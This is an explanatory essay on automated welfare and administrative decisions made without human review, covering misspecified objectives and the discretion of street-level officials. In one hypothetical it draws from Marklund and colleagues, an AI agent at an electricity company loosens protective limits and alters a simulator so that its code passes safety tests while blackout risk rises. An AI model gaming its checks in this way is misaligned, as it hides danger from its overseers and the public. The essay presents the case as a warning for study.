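# Automated systems without a human in the loop: how they miss human needs and social divisions, and what can be done

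## What does it mean for a system to run without a human in the loop?

Governments and companies use software to make decisions that officials and clerks used to make, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and which job applicants get an interview. Such a system runs without a human in the loop when it decides and acts with no person reviewing the case. Much of this work is routine, and few people object to it. For example, Kela, Finland's benefits agency, awards child benefit and the maternity grant by computer, and automatically stops a payment when a register shows that the recipient has died.

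The use of such systems is growing. Machines made about 20 per cent of Kela's decisions in February 2026, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a translation of easy-Finnish news bulletins, and the agency is buying an American system for almost 600 million euros that would raise the share to about 80 per cent. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states, which face financial penalties if they make too many errors in food stamp (SNAP) payments, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to check applications for mistakes before any money goes out. Critics argue that when nobody looks at the case, even a system that works as designed can miss what a person needs or treat one part of a society worse than another. A single benefit claim can illustrate most of the terms needed to assess that argument.

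### One claim, three arrangements

Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an article that sides with the people challenging the system in court, describes a hypothetical case. After an aunt dies, friends and relatives send money for the funeral to one member of the family, who collects it in her own bank account. She has no job and a household to feed, so after the burial she applies for the Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa's payment to people without a steady income. A program finds the deposits in her account and refuses her, and nobody asks what the money was for. The bank check is part of the real system, in which people can apply only online and the funds in their accounts determine whether they count as poor. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional, the legal scholar Mark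 Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the government appealed.

Suppose first that the program can only propose a refusal, and a caseworker, the human in the loop, must approve each decision before it takes effect. She may wonder why an account that stood empty for months received six deposits in one week, and she can phone to ask. Whether she can act on the answer depends on her discretion, meaning an official's authority to depart from the usual outcome because of the facts of a case. Without discretion, she would have to refuse even if she learned that the deposits were connected to a funeral.

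If the program issues refusals by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in, the supervisor is a human on the loop. She probably sees totals, such as applications received, the share refused and the length of the queue. She would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but one mistaken refusal looks like all the correct ones, so she will not find this woman unless the program flags the case. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses almost this situation. It argues that an automated welfare system should recognise income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, or hardship that no document shows, and alert a person. It also warns that many systems have no way to do this, and that people who deploy them wrongly assume the handover will happen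 anyway. The funeral money is such a conflict, since the claimant reports no income and her bank reports deposits. A designer can have the program respond by refusing the claim or by alerting a person.

A system runs without a human in the loop when the program decides and acts, and no person reviews the case. That leaves only the claimant to notice the mistake. She knows about the funeral, but she may not know that the deposits caused the refusal. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, which republishes a University of Helsinki release, says that complaining about automated decisions usually falls to the people affected, who cannot easily tell when to complain if they do not understand how the decision was made. People who never apply because they have no phone or data do not appear among the refusals. This problem is not limited to South Africa. Eurofound, the EU's agency for living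 and working conditions, counts at least five member states, plus Norway, where people can apply for one or more social benefits only online. It lists fewer chances for referral and support among the drawbacks of going digital.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) takes the three terms from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues. Its examples are health informatics for in the loop, industrial robots for on the loop, and collision detection for out of the loop. Leaving people out can be sensible, since a person reacts too slowly to prevent some collisions. Grant decisions don't need to be made in milliseconds, so the case for automating welfare has to rest on something else, usually cost, speed over thousands of claims, and consistency.

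### A matter of degree

Engineers have long treated automation as a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this habit from Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely, to the levels that carmakers and regulators now use for self-driving vehicles. For AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past alone, and an observer only monitors. An approver in this sense is therefore not a human in the loop, because most of the agent's steps go ahead without anyone's consent.

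Two features of this scheme matter for decisions about people. First, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask before each action, while a program that only does sums can run all day unsupervised, so better software is not in itself a reason to remove the person. Second, the levels measure how much the *user* is involved, and Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever requests the agent's services, which may be another AI agent. A claimant whose rent depends on the outcome need not be the user, so an agency could keep its own staff closely involved and still give the claimant no say.

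In practice, agencies mix these arrangements within one office. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrote in its *Official Information Act request* response (2025) that it grants the Winter Energy Payment automatically, and renews some benefits automatically when the system can confirm that the client meets every requirement, but that a staff member must always manage sanctions. This protects claimants, because a mistaken sanction harms someone who may have nothing else to live on, while the state bears most of the cost of a mistaken grant. Kela, by contrast, automatically refuses social assistance if the customer has not sent in bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automated processing.

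A person may also be present at one stage and absent from another. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a British trial shows why. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. Staff make every decision on those claims, but being picked already puts a claimant through an intrusive check. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab told IBTimes UK (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*) that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five find nothing wrong with the payment.

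Assigning a person to oversee a system doesn't necessarily put a human in the loop. In the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a process is equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output because a machine produced it.

### Rules, trained models and agents

How a system fails also depends on how it reaches its answer. The oldest kind of system is a set of fixed rules written as software. All of Kela's automated decisions work this way. The agency applies the legislation to undisputed facts and rules out machine learning and statistical modelling. Fixed rules fail when software applies them exactly as written to cases their writers did not foresee. The South African check uses bank deposits as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for income. This works for a household that lives on one salary, but it wrongly counts funeral collections, loans between cousins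 and payments into a stokvel, a South African savings club, as income. Everyone in the same position gets the same wrong answer, but a lawyer or journalist who obtains the rule can read it and identify the fault.

A trained model has no such line. Its developers collect past cases and use a program to adjust a large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs match the recorded results. The model then scores new cases by their resemblance to old ones. It can find patterns that nobody thought to write down, some of them useful, but it can also repeat imbalances in the records. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the British department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. This may have happened without anyone intending it. Detecting it requires comparing results across groups, which a single claimant can't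 do because she sees only her own letter.

AI agents can also take actions. Feng and colleagues define them as software systems that include at least one AI model and take actions within the environment they operate in, and they mention agents that shop online and repair computer code. Darapaneni and colleagues worry about errors that carry through to an agent's actions, as when it acts on a corrupted document. An agent's failures and successes are both harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. If an agent handled the funeral case from start to finish and misread the deposits as wages, it might refuse the grant, write to the claimant, close the file and report her to the tax office, all because of the first mistake. But an agent that can read and write ordinary language might instead message her to ask what the money was for, which the South African check never does.

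### Needs, preferences and social divisions

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they ask for it, while a preference is what they choose or say they would choose. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) contrasts needing rent money or a friend with needing a match to light a cigarette or money for a holiday home. People say they "need" all four, but only rent and friendship carry moral weight. Preferences can also conflict with needs. Young children prefer sweets to the vegetables they need, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, and an ill person may refuse a medicine.

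Philosophers dispute how sharp the line is between needs and desires. Refrigerators and internet access were once luxuries, and sceptics suspect that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The South African grant lends them some support, because a state that accepts only online applications has made internet access something a hungry person must have. Philosophers also worry about who decides what people need. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars choosing between a larger library and exercise equipment. The equipment serves their health and so looks like the need, yet it would be odd for an outsider to force it on them when they value the library more. Anyone who writes a list of needs into a program is in the same position as that outsider.

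The encyclopedia also distinguishes dispositional needs from occurrent ones. Sleep is a dispositional need because human beings in general need it. Someone who has been awake for twenty-four hours also has an occurrent need for sleep, meaning one that is current and unmet, while someone who has just woken does not. Designers can write dispositional needs into a system in advance, but to register an occurrent need, the system needs current information about the individual.

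A social division is a lasting divide between groups, based for example on class, ethnicity, language, religion or disability. Two neighbours who quarrel over a bus route only have a disagreement, but neighbours whose families have for generations gone to different schools, joined different unions and read different newspapers live on either side of a division. Dutch Protestants, Catholics and secular liberals lived much like that for close to a century, according to Lipset and Rokkan's *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), which became political science's standard account of such divisions. It calls them cleavages and identifies four at the root of Western Europe's party systems. Nation-building set the central culture against ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities in the provinces, and the state against the church. Industrialisation set landowners against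 industrialists, and employers and owners against workers and tenants.

Parts of Lipset and Rokkan's essay have held up better than others. In *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, Emanuele and Marino (2025) observe that Lipset and Rokkan never properly defined a cleavage. They also tested the essay's best-known thesis, that these divisions had frozen into place by the 1920s, on 17 countries and found the evidence inconclusive. Lipset and Rokkan themselves wrote that the political weight of each division differs between countries and shifts over time, so a fixed list of a society's divisions given to an automated system could become outdated.

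The account of the provinces applies best to automation. Minorities there resisted a state whose officials standardised everything, because the standard came from someone else's way of life. A check of bank accounts that counts deposits as income is a small standard of this kind. It suits people with payslips but misdescribes people who get by on money passed from hand to hand.

### The claim under examination

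The critics' charge can now take a precise form: *when no person reviews the case, nothing in the process registers needs and social divisions that the design left out.*

Read strictly, this is close to a truism, since a fixed rule with no input for funerals cannot respond to a funeral. Once it also covers trained models that pick up patterns nobody specified, agents that can ask questions, and claimants who appeal, we need evidence to tell whether it is true, and of which systems. Finnish law is cautious about automation. Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support* explains that, under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The rule is sensible, but it relies on somebody sorting the cases correctly beforehand, and a program would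 treat the funeral claim as routine.

When a system misses something, the lack of a human may not be the cause. If a caseworker with no discretion had applied the same deposit rule, the woman would still have gone without the grant, and the fault would lie with the rule. Human reviewers can also be biased. Kaya and Bogers cite studies in which recruiters judged otherwise identical CVs differently depending on whether the name sounded male or female, white or African-American. To blame automation, one has to show that a person doing the same job, with the same workload and powers, would have noticed the problem and been able to act on it.

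The remedy depends on whether the caseworker would have caught the error. If so, it makes sense to bring her back or give claimants a right to reach her. If the same rule would have bound her, the money is better spent on changing the rule, or on a system that asks claimants about the deposits before refusing them.

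## Why does a system neglect needs that nobody wrote into its objective?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that before people start a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it is running, they should check carefully whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. Unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but its objective leaves out the owner's need to sell the bottles.

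The instruction leaves out part of what the owner wants, and the factory gets far ahead of him before he notices. He could have avoided ruin with either a better instruction or an earlier look at the warehouse.

### Why nobody writes the complete instruction

Lawyers and economists know from contracts how hard it is to write a better instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a designer who gives a machine an objective with an employer who hires someone. Economists call the employer the principal and the person hired the agent. An ideal contract between them, a *complete contingent contract*, would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts always fall far short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200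 dollars, which looks complete but doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Their reasons for these gaps also apply to software. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and thinking of more of them costs money. Some facts are also too expensive to check. The South African deposit rule, which counts money in a bank account as income, could have missed funeral collections for any of these reasons. Its writers may never have thought of funerals, or they may have decided that an exception would cost too much. They may also have had no data that separates a cousin's gift from a wage, in which case more careful drafting would not have helped. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

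Contracts work even though they leave things out, because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. A robot whose objective counts only boxes has no implied terms, so it has no reason to avoid the vase.

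Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can solve this by writing society's norms into the machine, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe it will anger the gods. They propose instead to build machines that can consult norms as people do. An AI agent built on a current language model could probably work out that it should spare the vase, since the text it learned from is full of such norms. It might still break the vase if its training had rewarded it only for moving boxes.

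When a job has a part that is easy to measure and a part that is not, a strong reward for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. A repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to sell customers repairs they don't need. Economists have defended fixed salaries for teachers on similar grounds, since pay tied to test scores encourages teaching to the test. An employer may therefore do better with a weaker incentive. A benefits office that can count closed cases but not correct ones has the same problem.

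### A model of what gets left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses this reasoning mathematically. It describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility, U, increases with each of them. The software's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The software keeps changing the world to raise its score, which depends only on the J attributes, until the score reaches its maximum or comes arbitrarily close to it.

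By Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the software could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. That would raise the software's score, so the process would not have settled. This requires no hostility, because the unmentioned attribute adds nothing to the score and its resources can go to attributes that do.

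This alone does not prove harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which harm is certain. For every level of worth, however low, the set of possible states worth at least that much must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

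If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete objective eventually takes worth below the chosen level, however the software raises its score, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the condition fails, software can maximise at least one incomplete objective without worth staying below some chosen level.

The theorem's relevance then depends on whether the condition holds in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it does when each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. That seems right for a benefits office, where the first fraud cases investigators pursue probably yield more for the effort than the thousandth. Anyone who rejects the theorem for such an office would have to believe that enough recovered money can make up for any amount of hardship.

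### A benefits office in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks online content. Its objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. The same arithmetic applies to a benefits office. The labels and starting values below are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

Four things matter to the office: money recovered, cases closed, hard cases handled correctly and hardship avoided. The objective includes only the first two. Each of the four is measured by a number that cannot fall below 0, and total worth is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the office's limited resources. Because of the squaring, each further step uses more resources than the last, so going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

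The office starts with a backlog and careful staff, and the software then raises the two numbers in its objective together.

| Stage | Money recovered | Cases closed | Hard cases handled correctly | Hardship avoided | Score on the objective | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
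| Past the peak | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the software helps. The backlog shrinks, the office loses little care, and worth rises from 16 to 20. After that, each gain comes with a larger loss of care, and worth falls to 14.1, lower than before the office bought the software. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so a manager who watched only the score would see success at every stage.

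The loss depends on how far the neglected needs can fall. If a law required at least 3 each for hard cases and hardship avoided, the software would stop at about 6.4 each for the other two, and worth would be 18.8, still better than the start. Legal minimums can therefore protect people even from a badly chosen objective, but enforcing them requires someone who can measure hardship.

### What a person adds

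Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either change the objective or switch the software off. This achieves very little without a further assumption, because in the worst case the software could cause severe hardship to recover slightly more money, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the software is *efficient*, meaning that it does not waste resources. It may still let hardship grow, but only when that raises its score.

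The person then needs to know which attributes to include in the objective at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the worth that one more unit of it adds, divided by the resources that unit uses. In the example, each attribute adds 1 to total worth per unit and uses resources at a rate of 2s per unit, where s is its current value, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 1/2 for money recovered and cases closed, and only 1/14 for the other two. According to Theorem 3, if the objective consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any rise in the score also raises total worth, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state.

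By this test the office's original objective was correct. At the start, money and closures were the right attributes to pursue, and pursuing the other two would have lowered worth from the first step. The office's error was to keep the objective after the world had changed. At the peak all four sensitivities are 1/10, so no trade between attributes is worth making and the software should stop. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivities have swapped, to 1/2 for a hard case and 1/14 for a recovered pound, and a person who saw this would reverse the objective.

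Proposition 4 adds the *speed condition*: if the person resets the objective at each review, worth is guaranteed to rise as long as the software cannot leave the region around the current state where Theorem 3 holds before the next review. The distance it can travel is its speed multiplied by the time between reviews. If staff review the office's objective every three months and the software raises money and closures by one unit each between reviews, staff will see both at 2, 3, 4 and 5 and can stop at the peak. If it raises them by six units, the first review finds the office at (7, 7, 1, 1), where worth is 16, the same as at the start, and the software passed the peak some weeks earlier without staff seeing it. The region also shrinks as the sensitivities get closer to each other, so reviews have to become more frequent near the peak, when staff have least reason to worry.

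Wiener also warned that people may lose control of a machine simply by being slow, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. A benefits office has more time to react than a driver, but its automated system can still send out thousands of refusals between quarterly meetings.

Their other remedy, which needs no reviews, is to require the software to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. In the example, however, the software cannot improve the score under this rule. Hard cases and hardship, at 7 each, together use 98 of the 100 units, and money and closures already use the remaining 2, so worth stays at 16. If the office had started with spare capacity, say at (1, 1, 5, 5), the software could have safely raised worth to 20 under the same rule. The rule therefore does little for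 an organisation that is already stretched, as many welfare offices are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the software trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed. The office could first trade hard cases against money, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7) and a worth of 18, and then hardship against closures, which gives 20. But these trades require the objective to mention hard cases and hardship, which the office may have left out because it had no way to count them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that both remedies are hard to implement. In particular, it is hard to make software leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

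### What the guarantee takes for granted

The model assumes that the reviewer sees all L attributes at every review and knows how much each is worth at the margin. In the office, a weekly report shows the two numbers in the objective, but the other two may not appear anywhere. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. A manager who has an off switch but no news of hardship is in a similar condition. The guarantee therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out, and a reviewer who reads only the same two numbers as the software adds nothing to the guarantee.

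The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can weigh the harm of wrongly refusing a family against a recovered sum without difficulty, doubt or lapses of judgement. The model includes only one person, so it has no way to combine the very different weights that a finance ministry and a claimant would give to the same recovered money. The paper leaves uncertain preferences, the limits of human rationality and the combination of several people's preferences to future work.

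The model also idealises the software, which it assumes will search forever for ways to raise its score. A fixed rule like the South African check doesn't search. It refuses the same sort of claim every year and doesn't look for new ways to save money at the expense of the bereaved, so it neglects funerals without taking resources away from them. The model fits better when managers retune the thresholds every year to recover more, because the office as a whole, including its staff, is then maximising the score.

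The proofs don't require the agent to be a machine, and the contract theory that inspired them was about people. A team of clerks whose pay depended entirely on recoveries and closures could follow the same path from 16 to 20 and down to 14.1. Implied terms, such as shame, professional habit or fear of a scandal, might hold them back. If managers have trained these out of the clerks, replacing the clerks with software changes less than one would expect.

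### Mentioning everything is not enough

Listing everything people care about may not be enough, because an objective can mention every attribute and still weigh them badly. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a simplified measure does harm. Familiar measures of this kind include test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model insightful but too narrow, because it covers only objectives that leave attributes out entirely.

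Cross and colleagues studied that case using the example of a restaurant agent trained on an objective that rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. The agent has a limited budget, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction altogether, even though its objective rewards satisfaction. The researchers prove a general result about states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If people regard any of these states as terrible, then some objective that rewards every attribute will lead the agent to it.

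In the benefits office example, the harm depends on how far off the weights are. If the objective includes all four attributes but counts money and closures three times as heavily as the others, the software settles near (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), with a worth of 17.9, which is below the peak but better than the start. At ten to one, it settles near (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), and worth drops to 15.5. Rough weights can therefore do some good, but very lopsided ones do almost as much damage as leaving hardship out.

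Testing an objective before use doesn't remove the problem either. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches and so has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent's values agree with people's on the other three settings, but it ranks the crash highest. It would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and it would then choose the crash. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show only that such objectives can exist, not how often training would produce one, and that the example behind one of their main theorems is not a natural one. The proofs are still a reason to distrust a good test result for a system that searches hard for the highest score.

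*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a proof that following an objective does little harm if its error is small everywhere. If the objective misjudges every available course of action by at most ε, then at worst it undervalues the best course by ε and overvalues the course it ranks highest by ε, so following it is at most 2ε worse than taking the best course. The proof requires this bound to hold for every course, but designers usually know the error only for cases they have tested, and maximising may lead to cases they have not. In the railway example, the error is zero on three settings and as large as possible on the fourth. In the office example, the worth that the original objective omits can be anything from 0 to 14.1, so no small ε covers it.

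Even a perfect objective does not ensure perfect behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective exactly, because the data are imperfect, computing power is finite and the model can represent only some solutions. A welfare model whose objective listed every need would therefore still misjudge what some families need.

### How much would designers have to specify?

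In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to measure how much information a safe objective has to contain. They consider very capable agents with a fixed objective that judges outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. Their lower bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, which must be many because most will turn out to be unreachable. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might have to contain millions or billions of outcomes.

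Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent at an electricity company whose objective is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while both measures look excellent. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually block any one such trick once somebody has spotted it, but cannot list them all beforehand.

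The weak point of the bound is its assumption, in the basic form, that knowing one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other. By contrast, an official who finds out that refusing a grant for a funeral was wrong will probably think twice about refusing one for a wedding. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the proof to outcomes that come in clusters of similar value, and they argue that the requirement stays just as large. But their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all reachable or all out of reach. If at least one outcome in a large cluster were usually reachable, designers would have far less to specify.

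These results also do not describe every automated system. Under their conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and the risk comes from highly competent systems. A program that adds up bank deposits is not competent enough to cause this sort of catastrophe, but it can still leave a household without money for food.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. An agent with very little information about what people want can still do better than an agent with none, if it maximises a suitable objective to a suitable, limited degree. This matches the office, where the software was useful up to (5, 5, 5, 5) and harmful afterwards. But the proof only shows that a suitable degree exists. To find it, the office would still need somebody who could see hardship rising while the score improved.

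## What can a human official do that a fixed rule cannot?

A benefits office is most likely to hear about hardship from the staff who meet claimants. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such staff *street-level bureaucrats* in a 1969 working paper and later in a book. The term covers public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what people receive or what penalties they face, such as police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers. Both those who want to keep officials in these jobs and those who want to replace them usually point to this discretion.

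### Policy made at the counter

According to Alkhatib and Bernstein's *Street–Level Algorithms* (2019), scholars of politics before Lipsky mostly studied the elected officials who wrote policy. Lipsky argued that the real power lay with the people who carried it out. If police officers never stop drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the one on the sign. If a teacher waives a course's entry requirement for any student who asks, the requirement applies only to students who don't ask.

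Officials have this power partly because their instructions don't settle every case. Zacka (2018) did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States and describes the directives that such agencies inherit as often vague, ambiguous and conflicting, so staff have to fill the gaps themselves. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) divides what staff do into professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb. An experienced caseworker, for example, knows which document to ask for, judges whether a child's safety outweighs a parent's wishes, and uses shortcuts when many files are waiting.

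Lipsky thought an official's job contained a paradox. As Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, officials must both treat everyone alike by following rules set in advance and respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

### The girl on the canal boat

Suppose a town gives a free bus pass to every child who lives more than three miles from school. One family lives on a canal boat and moves to a new mooring every fortnight, so the daughter sleeps half a mile from school in some weeks and eight miles away in others. The application form asks for a home postcode, so the mother gives the postcode of the boatyard where the family gets its post, one mile from the school.

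A clerk who reads "boatyard" on a girl's application for a school travel pass may ask about it. She has never dealt with a home that moves, and the rule has no category for one, so she considers the pass's purpose, which is to get children to school when they live too far away to walk. The girl lives too far away for most of the year, so the clerk asks for a record of the moorings and grants the pass. When a fairground family applies in the spring, she already has an idea of how to handle their application.

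A program calculates the distance from the postcode, gets one mile and rejects the application. It will reject the next boat family's application too. If the mother appeals and wins, a designer may add a box for people without a fixed address, and later applications will then be decided correctly.

Alkhatib and Bernstein base their theory of *street-level algorithms* on a difference in timing between people and software. The term refers to software that makes decisions about people directly and so has to bridge the gap between a general policy and a particular case. A person can rethink what a rule covers when she faces a new case, before she decides. Software applies the rule's existing boundary, and at best its makers correct that boundary after the decision has caused harm.

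One of their examples is Facebook, where mothers protested in 2008 after the company acted against pictures of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures, and its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted if the baby was not feeding, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated each question because somebody had posted such a picture. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity removed some of these pictures without any such debate, because its training had already fixed the boundary.

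YouTube's software withheld advertising income from videos with the word "transgender" in the title. When the makers removed only that word, the videos earned money normally. YouTube eventually apologised, but by the time such software is retrained, it may have made hundreds of thousands of decisions.

More data will not necessarily help. Some people have such a rare combination of characteristics that a dataset a hundred times larger might include only one more case like theirs. Designers can send cases to a person when the program's confidence is low, but software often assigns high confidence to wrong answers. The boat family's claim would pass as a routine application.

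Alkhatib and Bernstein argue from examples and don't measure how often clerks and programs get unfamiliar cases wrong. They also assume that software needs feedback or more training before it can change its criteria. Language models have weakened that assumption since 2019, because one could read a letter about the boat and work out, without retraining, that the purpose of the pass covers the girl. The argument therefore applies fully to fixed rules and to models that only sort cases into categories, but less clearly to an AI agent that can read the mother's explanation. Like the clerk, the agent would still need to receive the letter and have the authority to depart from the postcode rule.

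### Where the discretion went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) shows with two Dutch examples that automation moves discretion to other people. In the first, student grants, officials decided for decades who was gifted and poor enough for a grant and how much to pay. They knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, an official might estimate their income.

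In the mid-1960s the department began installing computers, which at first only stored records and printed letters. But automating one step required staff to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s staff did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, employees typed in the forms and the computer made the decisions. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. By 2002 students were increasingly entering their own data, and the typists were disappearing too. Bovens and Zouridis call this a move from a street-level to a screen-level and finally to a system-level bureaucracy.

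Their other example is Dutch speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and if the driver didn't pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. Since then, cameras have photographed number plates and a central agency's computers have sent out the fines. The new law also ended the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a traffic sign was missing.

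Someone still has to decide what a vague legal term means, which data count and which databases to connect, and system designers and legal staff now make these choices. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected how they had done it. In the town with the bus passes, whoever chose to measure distance from a postcode also decided how boat families would be treated, probably without thinking of them.

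Like the South African deposit rule, the postcode rule goes wrong for everyone in the same position. But the town council can correct it once for everyone, which it can't do with the habits of twenty clerks. So Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to review how software translates the law, and agencies to publish their decision trees online.

### When nobody can complain

Alkhatib took the argument further in a 2021 paper, *To Live in Their Utopia*. In a blog post about it, *Utopia and loose threads*, he writes that the 2019 paper explained why software makes the wrong call in an unfamiliar situation but not why it gets into such situations. For an answer he turned to *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's book on how governments simplify the societies they administer. The 2021 paper compares large algorithmic systems that harm marginalised groups to the sprawling administrative states in Scott's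 book, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021).

Alkhatib argues that a model can explain what is in its data only by other things in its data. If one American has 8 dollars and a neighbour has 250,000, and the data contain nothing about slavery, the model will link the gap to a postcode or something similar. People whose lives fit the data have no trouble with the system, but others have to live with decisions that leave out something important about them.

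According to a passage quoted in *To Live in their Utopia*, a set of reading notes on the paper, this becomes absurd when the people a system mistreats lack the standing to complain. Suppose the bus pass website accepts an appeal only if the program measured the distance wrongly. The program measured the distance to the boatyard correctly, so the mother has no grounds for appeal, and the refusal stands even though nobody at the town hall would defend it.

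### What discretion costs

The Dutch officials who phoned students to ask how they were doing also gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The clerk in the bus pass case might have disliked people who live on boats, or been too tired to ask about the boatyard, and a colleague might have refused the fairground family.

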